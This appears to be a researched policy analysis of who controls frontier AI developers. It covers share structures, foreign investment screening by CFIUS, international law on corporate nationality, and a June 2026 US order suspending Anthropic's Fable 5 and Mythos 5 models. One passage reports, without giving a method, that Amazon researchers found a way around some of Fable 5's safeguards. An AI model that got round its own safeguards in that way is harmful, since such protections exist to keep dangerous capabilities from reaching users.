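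The fifth row comes from Delaware law, which lets a class of shareholders vote separately on a charter amendment that damages its rights, such as one that reduces its claim on dividends. This rule is also one of the exceptions under which Class N shares can vote.

Class F could also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition period begins, after which Anthropic redeems the share without payment. The trust would keep its board majority and Class A would elect the rest. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board would then be divided into three groups serving three-year terms, so a hostile investor would have to win elections over several years. Class F is unlikely to end soon if the founders stay, but a restraint commitment might have to last for decades.

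Shareholders can also sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the owners' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. If a company of this type is listed, Delaware lets anyone with at least $2 million of its stock sue the directors for failing to strike that balance. A foreign fund, like an American one, could argue that a voluntary pause had neglected its investment. Either would probably lose, because the law protects an informed, disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

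### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI's investors own shares in a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The company adopted this structure in October 2025, after agreeing terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. At that time the Foundation held about 26% of the equity and Microsoft about 27%, and later funding rounds have diluted both stakes. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. A committee of the Foundation's board can also halt the release of a model on safety grounds.

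SoftBank therefore cannot elect a director with its 13% stake, any more than a 1% shareholder could. It has not disclosed any right to a seat on the board. Shareholders may have votes on other matters, such as a merger, but OpenAI's prospectus should give a fuller account of these than is available now.

Microsoft has no seat either, but under the October 2025 terms it kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. That licence, rather than the size of its stake, gives Microsoft better access to OpenAI's technology than any foreign shareholder is known to have.

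At SpaceX control belongs to one person. Musk has 42% of the equity and most of the votes, because the company has two classes of shares and his carry more votes than the public's. Suppose that his shares have ten votes each, a common ratio in such structures, and that everyone else's have one:

(42 × 10) ÷ (42 × 10 + 58 × 1) = 420 ÷ 478 = 88%

The actual percentage would be lower if other insiders also held high-vote shares. On the same assumptions, the 1.1% stake of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund would carry about 0.2% of the votes. Founder control is common in technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Benzinga.

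### Can foreign shareholders influence research without votes?

Many small foreign holdings do not add up to control over research at any of the three companies. Dispersed shareholders also rarely act together. When a Japanese saver owns Anthropic through an American index fund, the fund's manager votes the shares.

Investors without votes may still have influence, because a company that wants more money has an incentive to keep them happy. Dario Amodei accepted part of this argument in his July 2025 staff memo about raising money in the Gulf, writing that the implicit promise of investing in later rounds could give such investors some "soft power" and make other requests harder to resist. His answer was to accept narrowly financial investments and refuse any further demands.

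When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, it kept the right to cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. SoftBank could press for the change without votes because OpenAI needed the money and SoftBank had not yet paid most of it. Investors in the October 2024 round, most of them American, had already used this kind of leverage to negotiate a similar right to get their money back.

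Neither example concerns a decision about what to train. Nobody has published evidence that a foreign shareholder changed a frontier developer's research plans, although a private conversation between a fund and a chief executive would leave little trace. When Anthropic listed, Amodei promised that it would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Investors cannot enforce that promise, but the share structure makes it easier to keep because no investor can remove him over it.

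The same structure constrains domestic shareholders. Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic, probably far more than all foreign investors combined, but they have no general vote. Amazon would own 23.8% of the company if it converted all its notes into shares, but a contractual cap limits its stake, and it has chosen not to waive the cap. Google's contract caps its stake at 14.99%, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026).

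Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. A foreign fund that bought some of Amazon's shares would therefore gain votes that Amazon never had, though Founder LLC would keep its majority.

So a home state that wants to restrain these companies has to bind a small group of people. These are the founders and directors at Anthropic, where the trust chooses most of the directors, the directors and executives at OpenAI, under the Foundation's board, and Musk at SpaceX. Their nationality makes little difference. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was born in Britain and Musk in South Africa, but American law applies to both as executives of American companies.

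Concentrated control makes it clear whose behaviour has to change, but it also means shareholders could not vote out a founder who defied an order. The government would have to rely on its own penalties. Shareholders also could not vote to stop the founders from slowing down. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic does not intend to slow much on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. If that is right, the obstacle to an Anthropic slowdown is competition between developers, which would exist even if every shareholder were American.

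### Foreign ownership limits in SpaceX's licences

SpaceX faces ownership rules that come from its satellites and defence work. It uses radio frequencies, and Section 310 of the Communications Act of 1934 governs the licences for them. A foreign government or its representative may not hold such a licence at all. For broadcasting, certain aeronautical services and common carriers (companies that offer communications to the general public, such as telephone networks), the law also limits foreign shareholding:

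- Foreigners may not own or vote more than 20% of the stock of the company that holds the licence, although the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has relaxed this for some common carriers.
- If another company controls the licence holder, the threshold is 25% of the controlling company's stock. The FCC can allow more, and may refuse or revoke the licence if it finds that doing so serves the public interest.

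These percentages do not cover every satellite licence, and they may not cover one for a service that SpaceX offers on private terms rather than as a common carrier. Where they apply, the law counts shares that foreigners own as well as shares they vote, so non-voting stock would not avoid the limit.

The 25% threshold allows substantial foreign ownership. Musk, an American citizen, holds 42% of the equity, so foreigners would have to own about 43% of the remaining shares to reach it (25 ÷ 58). Since xAI became part of SpaceX, a foreign fund's shares count towards the telecommunications limit even if it bought them to invest in the AI business.

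The defence rules have no fixed percentage. A company that needs access to classified information must obtain a facility clearance, and the government asks whether it is under foreign ownership, control or influence. Under the regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, that means a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it uses it, to direct the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The company must report when foreigners own 5% or more of any class of its shares. If the government sees a risk, it can require safeguards:

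- For a minority investor with no right to a board seat, the board can pass a resolution that excludes the investor from classified information.
- For an investor with effective control, the government can require American citizens whom it has approved to vote the shares through a proxy agreement or voting trust.

A separate statute, 10 U.S.C. 4874, bars the Defense Department from awarding a company that a foreign government controls any contract that requires access to the most sensitive categories of information, unless the department grants a waiver. A 1.1% Saudi stake in a company that Musk controls falls far short of foreign government control. Export rules also forbid SpaceX to share controlled rocket data with foreign nationals without authorisation, even inside the United States, so owning shares does not entitle the Saudi fund to see it.

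These rules give the government regular information about SpaceX's foreign owners and a way to act if one becomes too powerful, but they do not govern what SpaceX may train. Anthropic and OpenAI do not operate satellites, so the Section 310 percentages do not restrict who may own either company. The clearance rules, however, apply to any developer that holds a facility clearance.

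## What can CFIUS and other investment screening prevent?

A foreign government's fund can buy 2% of Anthropic on the Nasdaq without seeking US government approval, provided it gets only ordinary shares. American screening rules apply mainly to purchases that give the buyer control, a place in the boardroom, technical information or a role in decisions. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that the Treasury chairs, applies these rules. Its powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, and it may use them only to address national security risks.

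### A 2% purchase under the rules

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a foreign government buys 2% of Anthropic's existing shares. At the first day's closing price, it would pay about $26 billion. If all the shares were Class A, they would carry about 1.7% of the general vote, because the founders' single Class F share has just over half.

CFIUS can review a purchase of any size that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business. The current regulation, *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR), defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the holder uses it. These include selling the company's main assets, relocating its research facilities, choosing new lines of business and dismissing senior managers. No fixed percentage of ownership determines control. In the regulation's examples, a foreign company with 7% of the votes has control because it can also terminate the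 American company's significant contracts. Another, with 13% and one of seven board seats, does not, because its only other rights are standard protections for minority investors, such as a right to buy new shares to keep its percentage from shrinking. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is about the same size as the second company's but comes with no disclosed board seat, so it appears to bring less influence.

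CFIUS also considers whether several foreign holders belong to the same government or have agreed to act together. Shares held by Abu Dhabi's MGX and Mubadala could therefore count as one block. At Anthropic, where the founders can outvote any block, foreign holders could gain control only through a contract.

The rules also make an exception for small passive stakes. According to the 2020 text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, a purchase that leaves a foreign person with 10% or less of the votes is not a control transaction if its sole purpose is passive investment, whatever its dollar value. According to the copy of the definition on CustomsMobile, the buyer must also not have or develop any other purpose, and a negotiated right to appoint a director is enough to lose the exception. If CFIUS counted votes the way Anthropic's general elections do, a passive fund could buy 20%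 of the Class A shares, worth about $150 billion, before reaching the limit (20% × 49.9% = 10%).

The 2% purchase does not bring control, but CFIUS may still have authority to review it. In 2018 Congress extended that authority to some non-controlling investments in sensitive kinds of American companies. The definition of these companies, which FindLaw reproduces, covers those that develop critical technologies, perform certain functions for critical infrastructure, or collect sensitive personal data about US citizens.

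SpaceX qualifies because the government controls exports of its rocket technology. For Anthropic and OpenAI, personal data is the easier basis for qualifying. The rules cover several kinds of identifiable data, including health data, if a company holds such data on more than a million people. A company that stores millions of users' conversations about their illnesses very probably qualifies. It is less clear whether a frontier model is itself a critical technology, a term that mostly covers items under export control. In January 2025 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

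If the company is of a sensitive kind, the fund's rights decide whether CFIUS can review the investment. According to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, any one of these is enough:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate a director
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about sensitive personal data, critical technologies or critical infrastructure

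A fund that buys shares on the stock exchange gets none of these rights, but a fund can negotiate one, such as a board observer's seat, even if its shares carry no votes. In one example on govinfo, CFIUS can review a 4% investor's purchase because the investor's representative may observe board meetings, although the investor has no voting rights. In another, CFIUS can review a purchase that gives the investor only a right to be consulted about licensing a critical technology. TSMC holds non-voting shares in Anthropic, and its purchase would also fall under the rules if it had negotiated such a right.

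The rule on technical information covers only know-how needed to make a critical technology or know-how about the workings of critical infrastructure. If frontier models are not critical technologies, a fund could learn a great deal about how a developer trains them without making its investment reviewable.

### When must a foreign government's fund file?

Most filings are voluntary, but the parties must file in two situations, one of which involves foreign governments. Under eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, it applies when the buyer acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive company and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in the buyer. The fund in the example easily meets the 49% test, but its 2% purchase is far below 25%.

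The calculation is more complicated when a government owns the buyer through another company. Suppose that a state holds 75% of a parent company, which holds 51% of the buyer. The rules treat the parent's holding as 100%, so the state's share of the buyer is 75%. If the parent held only 49% it would not count as a parent, and the two percentages would be multiplied:

75% × 49% = 36.75%

The state would then be below the threshold. For a fund run by a general partner (the firm that manages the money), the threshold applies to the state's share of that firm.

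The other situation involves critical technologies, and the stake can be any size. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires a filing if the buyer is getting control or one of the rights listed above and the United States would require an authorisation to export the company's technology to that buyer. A Saudi fund that bought 2% of SpaceX with a board observer seat would almost certainly have to file at least 30 days before completing the purchase, but it would not have to file if it simply bought 2% on the Nasdaq. Since December 2024, the maximum penalty for failing to file has been $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

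The table applies the rules to a government-owned fund investing in a developer of a sensitive kind.

| What the fund gets | Can CFIUS review the purchase? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, ordinary shares only | No | No |
| 2% and an observer's place on the board | Yes | Only if an export authorisation would be needed |
| 2% and a veto over dismissing senior executives | Yes, as a control transaction | Only if an export authorisation would be needed |
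| 30% of the votes and a board seat | Yes | Yes |

Investors from a few close allies are exempt from some of these rules. The Treasury's list of excepted states has consisted of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, so Gulf and Singaporean funds and Japan's SoftBank do not qualify.

Foreign money can also reach a developer indirectly. CFIUS's review of non-controlling investments does not cover a Gulf fund that invests through a Californian venture firm if an American general partner makes the decisions and the fund gets no technical information or similar rights. An ordinary loan from a foreign bank is also exempt, unless a default could give the bank control, or shares and special rights.

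### From filing to decision

Parties that file choose between a short declaration and a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration. It can clear the purchase, ask for a full notice, start its own review, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the information given. In that last case, they may complete the purchase, but CFIUS can still review it later.

A notice starts a review of up to 45 days, and CFIUS can add an investigation of up to 45 more, with a further 15 in extraordinary circumstances. A purchase that would give a foreign government control goes to investigation unless officials determine that it will not harm national security. There are four main outcomes:

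- CFIUS clears the purchase without conditions.
- CFIUS clears it with a mitigation agreement, a binding set of conditions.
- The parties withdraw, either to file again or to give up.
- The president suspends or prohibits the purchase, or orders the buyer to sell.

If CFIUS refers a case to the president, he has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. Everything before that is normally confidential, including whether the parties filed.

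A purchase that CFIUS has cleared has "safe harbor": neither CFIUS nor the president can normally reopen it unless the parties gave false information or seriously broke a mitigation agreement. If a purchase was within CFIUS's jurisdiction but the parties never filed it, CFIUS can still review it and the president can still order it undone. In July 2025 President Trump ordered two Chinese-controlled companies to give up Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video wall equipment that they had bought in 2020.

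CFIUS searches press reports, commercial databases, tips and intelligence for transactions that were not filed with it. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine. This search is the part of the system most relevant to the investor with Chinese military links who quietly acquired SpaceX shares.

### What CFIUS did in 2025

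CFIUS received 140 declarations and 207 notices in 2025, or 347 filings in all, according to its annual report. Because many parties filed twice, the National Law Review estimates that the filings cover about 274 separate transactions. CFIUS investigated 114 of the notices. Parties withdrew 61 notices, refiled 51 of them, and abandoned ten purchases. They abandoned seven of the ten because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they refused the ones it proposed.

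CFIUS cleared 15 notices with mitigation agreements. It applied conditions to 25 in total, counting abandoned purchases and interim protections. At the end of the year it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, including those from earlier years. The president prohibited two purchases and ordered the buyers to divest. The report does not name the purchases in that passage, but one was probably the purchase of Jupiter Systems.

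Mitigation agreements have become rarer. According to the National Law Review, CFIUS cleared 21% of notices with one in 2023 and 7% in 2025. The review's 2024 figure, 9.6%, excludes repeat filings, while the 7% includes them. Without the 37 notices that parties refiled within 2025, that year's share is 15 of 170, or 8.8%, so the drop from 2024 is smaller than it looks.

Investors from the United Arab Emirates and Singapore file often:

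| CFIUS filings | United Arab Emirates | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations, 2025 | 6 | 13 |
| Notices, 2025 | 18 | 10 |
| Total, 2025 | 24 | 23 |
| Filings involving critical technology companies, 2025 | 8 | 7 |
| Notices, 2023 to 2025 | 61 | 43 |

Over the three years, 42 of the Emirati notices concerned finance, information and services, a category that includes both AI developers and accounting firms. Singaporean investors used the short form for more than half of their filings, and Emirati investors used it for a quarter of theirs. This may be because Singaporean investors expect fewer objections, or because the two groups are buying different kinds of company.

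### Has CFIUS reviewed a Gulf stake in a frontier developer?

No public record shows that CFIUS reviewed a Gulf fund's stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Because filings are confidential, the lack of a record is only weak evidence that no review took place. But many of these purchases may have been outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. The narrowly financial investments that Dario Amodei was willing to accept from the Gulf are almost exactly the kind that CFIUS cannot review.

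The closest known cases involve AI chip companies. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the US government had made Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Sam Altman had backed. CFIUS also reviewed a planned investment by Abu Dhabi's G42 in the Californian chip maker Cerebras. The review helped delay Cerebras's stock market listing. The companies changed the plan so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and in March 2025 Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

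These cases show that CFIUS will act on Gulf investments in AI when it has jurisdiction and sees a risk. The United States worried at the time that advanced chips or designs might reach China through the Gulf. Nobody suggested that Gulf investors would make an American company build AI too quickly.

### Faster approval for friendly investors

Since February 2025, the Trump administration's America First Investment Policy has directed CFIUS to speed up reviews of investments from allies and partners and to restrict Chinese investment in sensitive sectors. The policy also welcomes passive investment from any country. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, it favors mitigation agreements with "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time" over open-ended obligations.

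The Treasury launched the Known Investor pilot programme in 2025 to provide the fast track. Foreign investors submit detailed information before they plan a particular purchase, so that CFIUS does not have to gather it all again for each filing. The law firm Mayer Brown writes on Mondaq that the programme is moving towards formal rules and that investors with good compliance records and "favorable nationalities" could benefit. An Emirati fund that files every few months would have reason to apply, but the names of the participants are not public.

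The policy makes it more likely that foreign government funds will own more of the American AI industry. If those governments later objected to a halt, the objections would come from investors the United States had encouraged. The preference for short obligations also fits poorly with a long-lasting commitment to restraint.

### Can screening restrain AI development?

CFIUS reviews purchases and their buyers. A developer owned entirely by Americans could train a model of any size without dealing with CFIUS, and so could Anthropic, even on the day a foreign fund bought 2% of its shares.

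The law ties its remedies closely to the foreign buyer. To prohibit a purchase, the president must find both that there is credible evidence the buyer might take action that threatens national security and that other laws do not give him adequate authority to deal with the threat. A mitigation agreement must address a risk that arises from the purchase. If a model would be equally dangerous whoever owned the company, the danger does not arise from the purchase, so a cap on training would be hard to justify as a condition of approval.

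The committee's criteria may even favour faster training. Section 721 lists the effect on American technological leadership among the factors to consider, so a foreign investor that gained real influence over a developer and used it to argue for slower training might look like a national security threat. The committee would probably not see a threat in an investor that argued for faster training, unless it also wanted the technology for itself.

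A determined government could still try to use CFIUS. Frontier developers need enormous amounts of capital, and some foreign investors will want more than ordinary shares. If a developer gave such an investor a board seat, CFIUS could insist that the developer keep its training in the United States and admit inspectors. CFIUS already uses similar conditions. Those it lists for 2025 include keeping certain facilities and operations in the country, restricting the transfer of technical information, and consulting the government before certain business decisions. Officials made 40 site visits that year to interview staff and check records and access controls. That experience would be useful to anyone who might have to verify a limit on AI training.

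But such conditions would cover only developers that had made a reviewable deal. A developer could avoid them by taking passive investment or by financing itself from profits, as Google and Meta largely can. The United States could not honestly tell China that American companies were restrained if that depended on who had bought shares in each one.

Another obstacle is that most of the important foreign stakes would already exist if the United States signed an agreement in 2028. CFIUS could not reopen those it had cleared, and it would have no jurisdiction over holdings that had stayed passive.

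The penalties are modest too. The Mondaq analysis of the 2025 figures lists fines of $60 million, $18 million and $8.5 million for broken mitigation agreements in 2024, and apparently none in 2025. The legal maximum is far higher and can reach the value of the transaction, but a $60 million fine would not deter a company of Anthropic's size.

Screening has some value for an agreement because it can stop a foreign state from acquiring control of a developer and then moving the business out of American jurisdiction. In one example on govinfo, a foreign company buys the assets of an American business to use them abroad, and CFIUS can review the purchase. It could not do so if the foreign company bought only the American company's software, because software alone is not a business. A sale or licence of model weights might fall outside review for the same reason, and would then be a matter for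 export controls. CFIUS also does not normally review a foreign investor who starts a new American laboratory from nothing, since there is no existing business to acquire.

### What a golden share and a statute can add

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the purchase that June, after the companies signed a national security agreement. According to another note on Mondaq, the agreement gave the US government a "golden share" and included pledges to invest $11 billion and avoid layoffs.

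A golden share gives its holder powers out of proportion to its value. The one in US Steel carries no claim on the company's profits, but it lets the president appoint a director and block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, moving production abroad or cutting the promised investment. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its works in Granite City, Illinois. According to the Wall Street Journal, the company reversed the decision after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the president would use his powers under the share.

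The Granite City episode shows that the government can use a foreign purchase to gain lasting influence over an American company's operations. A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over training runs above a certain size, but this is an unlikely route to restraint. Nippon Steel accepted the share because it wanted the whole company and could not complete the purchase without approval. A fund buying 1% or 2% does not need approval, so the government has no approval to offer in exchange for a share. The president would hold the veto, and another country could not compel him to use it. The government also does not need a foreign buyer to obtain a veto, since it could negotiate for a share directly, as it has for stakes in other industries.

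When a CFIUS review does not lead to a sale, Congress can legislate, as it did with TikTok. In 2020, after a CFIUS review, Trump ordered the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell TikTok's American business. Lawsuits followed, and ByteDance negotiated conditions with CFIUS for years without reaching a final agreement. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold control of it by 19 January 2025, with one 90-day extension allowed. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

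Unlike a CFIUS order, the statute applied to continuing ownership without requiring a recent purchase, and it penalized the American companies that carried the product. A restraint statute could use the same method. If a developer moved a forbidden training run to an investor state, Congress could bar American app stores and cloud companies from offering the resulting model. Losing its largest market would remove much of the developer's reason for moving. The law would work just as well against a developer with no foreign shareholders, because Congress could define the banned product by how it was trained.

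Trump took office the day after ByteDance's deadline to sell TikTok, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and postponed enforcement repeatedly. TikTok stayed available for another year. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred the American business to a new company in which it kept 19.9%, just below the law's 20% ownership limit for companies from countries such as China. MGX, Oracle and the American investment firm Silver Lake each took 15%. The United States had a clear statute and a unanimous court ruling, but enforcement still depended on the president's willingness to act. Shareholders' legal rights had little to do with the delay, although ByteDance's American investors had a great deal of money at stake and the app had about 170 million American users.

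### Britain and the European Union

A separate U.S. Treasury rule, in force since January 2025, restricts some American investment in Chinese technology. Other governments screen foreign investment too. In the European Union, the member states decide whether to block a purchase. Under a 2019 regulation, they exchange information about foreign investments, and the European Commission can give an opinion but cannot block a purchase. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 on a new regulation that would require every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive fields, including AI. The French government would decide whether a Gulf fund could buy a large stake in Mistral, the French AI developer. It reviews purchases in sensitive sectors when an investor from outside Europe crosses 25% of a company's votes, or 10% if the company is listed.

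Unlike the American law, Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. A buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company that does specified work in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. Such a purchase is legally void if completed without approval. The government can also examine smaller stakes that give the buyer material influence over a company's policy, and purchases of assets, including intellectual property. In July 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company, a kind of transaction that CFIUS normally cannot review.

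A 2% passive stake would generally fall outside the British rules too. The Act applies only to acquisitions, and it does not cover those completed before November 2020. Google bought DeepMind, the London laboratory that now leads its AI research, in 2014, so the British government cannot use that purchase to impose conditions on what DeepMind trains.

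## Does foreign ownership limit a government's power to order a developer to stop?

A company with foreign shareholders remains under its home state's jurisdiction. The United States can give Anthropic or OpenAI the same orders it could give them if every shareholder were American, and in some situations foreign ownership gives it extra powers. The president's authority to order a stop to a training run is still weak, because no American statute clearly authorizes such an order.

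### Territory, nationality and effects

International law distinguishes a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A state may send its police or inspectors only where it has territorial authority or another state's consent. It may make rules for people and events abroad if it has a sufficient connection to them, usually through territory, nationality or effects within its territory.

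Territory is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. A state can regulate what happens inside its borders, including what foreigners do there, so American law applies to a training run in a Texas data centre regardless of who owns the computers.

A state can regulate its citizens and companies abroad because they are its nationals. The United States could forbid Anthropic to train a model in Norway and punish the company at home if it disobeyed. American inspectors, however, could not enter the Norwegian data centre without Norway's permission.

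Effects within a state's territory are the most contested ground for jurisdiction. In 1945 an American appeals court applied US antitrust law to a cartel of foreign aluminium producers because they had intended to restrict imports into the United States and had succeeded. The European Union's AI Act has a related basis, since it covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are established.

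Owning shares does not create any of these connections. Abu Dhabi can tell MGX how to vote its Anthropic shares because MGX is an Emirati company, but it cannot lawfully order Anthropic to continue a training run in Texas that the United States has forbidden.

Most countries give a company the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, but some use the country where it is managed. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco, so it is American under either test.

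A foreign subsidiary, however, has its own nationality. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. One of them, Sensor Nederland, belonged to a Texan group. A court in The Hague treated it as Dutch because it was incorporated under Dutch law, and ordered it to deliver. The United States can partly avoid this problem by ordering the American parent to act, since the parent controls what the subsidiary does.

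### Barcelona Traction

The leading judgment on corporate nationality concerned Barcelona Traction, Light and Power, a company set up in Toronto in 1911 to supply electricity to Catalonia. According to Belgium, Belgians later owned most of the shares. After the Spanish Civil War, Spain refused to release the foreign currency the company needed to pay interest on its sterling bonds. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its business passed to a new Spanish company. Belgium sued Spain at the International Court of Justice on behalf of the Belgian shareholders.

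On 5 February 1970 the court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. It reasoned that a company is legally separate from its shareholders, so a measure against the company can damage their interests without violating their rights. Shareholders would have a claim of their own only if the state infringed their rights as shareholders, such as the right to vote, to receive declared dividends or to share in what remained after liquidation. Normally, only the company's national state could bring a claim for a wrong done to the company. That state was Canada, where the company was incorporated and had kept its registered office, accounts and share register for decades.

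Barcelona Traction decided which states may bring a claim over a measure against a company, and left open which states may impose one. It matters for AI because it determines a company's nationality without counting shareholders, which leaves the shareholders' governments little standing to object. Spain had acted against the company, Canada was the company's national state, and Belgium brought the claim for the Belgian majority shareholders. If the United States halted Anthropic, it would be both the state that acted, like Spain, and the company's national state, like Canada. Singapore, bringing a claim for GIC, would be in Belgium's position, but with about 1% of the company instead of a majority. No state would bring a claim on Anthropic's own behalf, since that right would belong to the United States, which would not sue itself.

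This rule looks harsh on shareholders when the state that harms a company is also the state that is supposed to protect it. The court did not resolve that problem in 1970. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, proposed a narrow exception that would let the shareholders' state bring a claim if the offending state had required the company to incorporate there as a condition of doing business. In 2007, in a case about two companies that a Guinean businessman had set up in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the court declined to decide whether the exception was already law, because Congo had imposed no such requirement. The United States did not impose one on Anthropic either, as its founders chose to incorporate in Delaware.

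The judges in 1970 also thought that protecting shareholders would create confusion, because the shares of international companies are widely scattered and often change hands. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November, and dozens of governments could claim to speak for some of its owners. Many investment treaties let shareholders claim compensation despite this judgment, but that affects only what an order might cost the government.

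### Why the shareholders can stay out of it

If Anthropic ignored a lawful order to stop a training run, a federal court could issue an injunction. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the injunction would bind the company, its officers, employees and agents, and anyone with notice of it who actively helped them defy it. A cloud provider that knowingly kept the machines running could be held in contempt of court. Amazon might therefore be bound as a supplier of computing power, though not as a shareholder. GIC would have no part in the proceedings unless it helped Anthropic disobey.

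Even complete foreign ownership would make little difference. Women sued Sumitomo Shoji America, a New York company wholly owned by a Japanese trading house, saying it hired only Japanese men for executive jobs. The company argued that a treaty between the United States and Japan let it choose its own executives. In 1982 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. Under the treaty, a company had the nationality of the place where it was incorporated, so Sumitomo's subsidiary was American and had to obey American employment law. SoftBank owns 13% of OpenAI, so it has a much weaker basis for claiming that OpenAI is partly Japanese.

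### Is a state fund immune?

Courts generally do not hear claims against foreign states, and this immunity can extend to sovereign wealth funds. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 governs the immunity of foreign governments and their "agencies and instrumentalities", which include separate bodies that are organs of the state or in which the state owns most of the shares. Mubadala probably qualifies. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that the state must own those shares directly, so if Abu Dhabi owns MGX only through other companies, MGX would have to show that it is an organ of the government to qualify.

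A developer does not gain sovereign immunity when a fund that has it buys shares. Anthropic is far from majority state ownership, and the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act excludes companies that are citizens of an American state. A Delaware corporation is such a citizen, so it would not qualify even if a foreign government owned it outright.

The fund itself can lose its immunity through commercial activity connected with the United States. In 1992 the Supreme Court allowed creditors to sue Argentina over its bonds because a state that issues bonds is acting as a private borrower would. Private investors also buy shares, so a fund that broke a shareholder agreement or traded on inside information could probably face a civil claim. In a 2023 case about a Turkish state-owned bank, the court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act gives no protection against criminal prosecution, but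 it left open whether the common law might.

State funds keep some privileges, but these don't affect whether the United States may order Anthropic to stop a training run. The funds pay no US income tax on most dividends from American shares, provided they do not control the company. A creditor of Abu Dhabi's government could not normally seize the shares Mubadala owns to collect the debt, because the law treats the fund as a separate entity. Immunity in court does not stop a president from freezing a foreign state's assets, as President Biden did with the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

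### The June 2026 restrictions

The US government first intervened explicitly to limit the release of a frontier model in June 2026. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June as a safer version of its Mythos model, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the workaround, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

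The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it had disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

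In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it was complying with the directive but disagreed with it. It argued that it had seen evidence of only a narrow weakness and that other companies' public models could find the same software flaws. It said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by Congress.

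On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. He withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

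#### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulations allow the bureau to notify a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the export will reach a foreign military intelligence service. Just Security notes that Commerce has fairly regularly sent these notices, known as "is informed" letters, to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

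Using such an order to restrict a chatbot was new, and lawyers doubted it on several grounds. The rule on military intelligence covers a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order covered every foreigner. It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model is an export. A user in Toronto who types a question into Claude gets an answer but not the model's weights. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power now.

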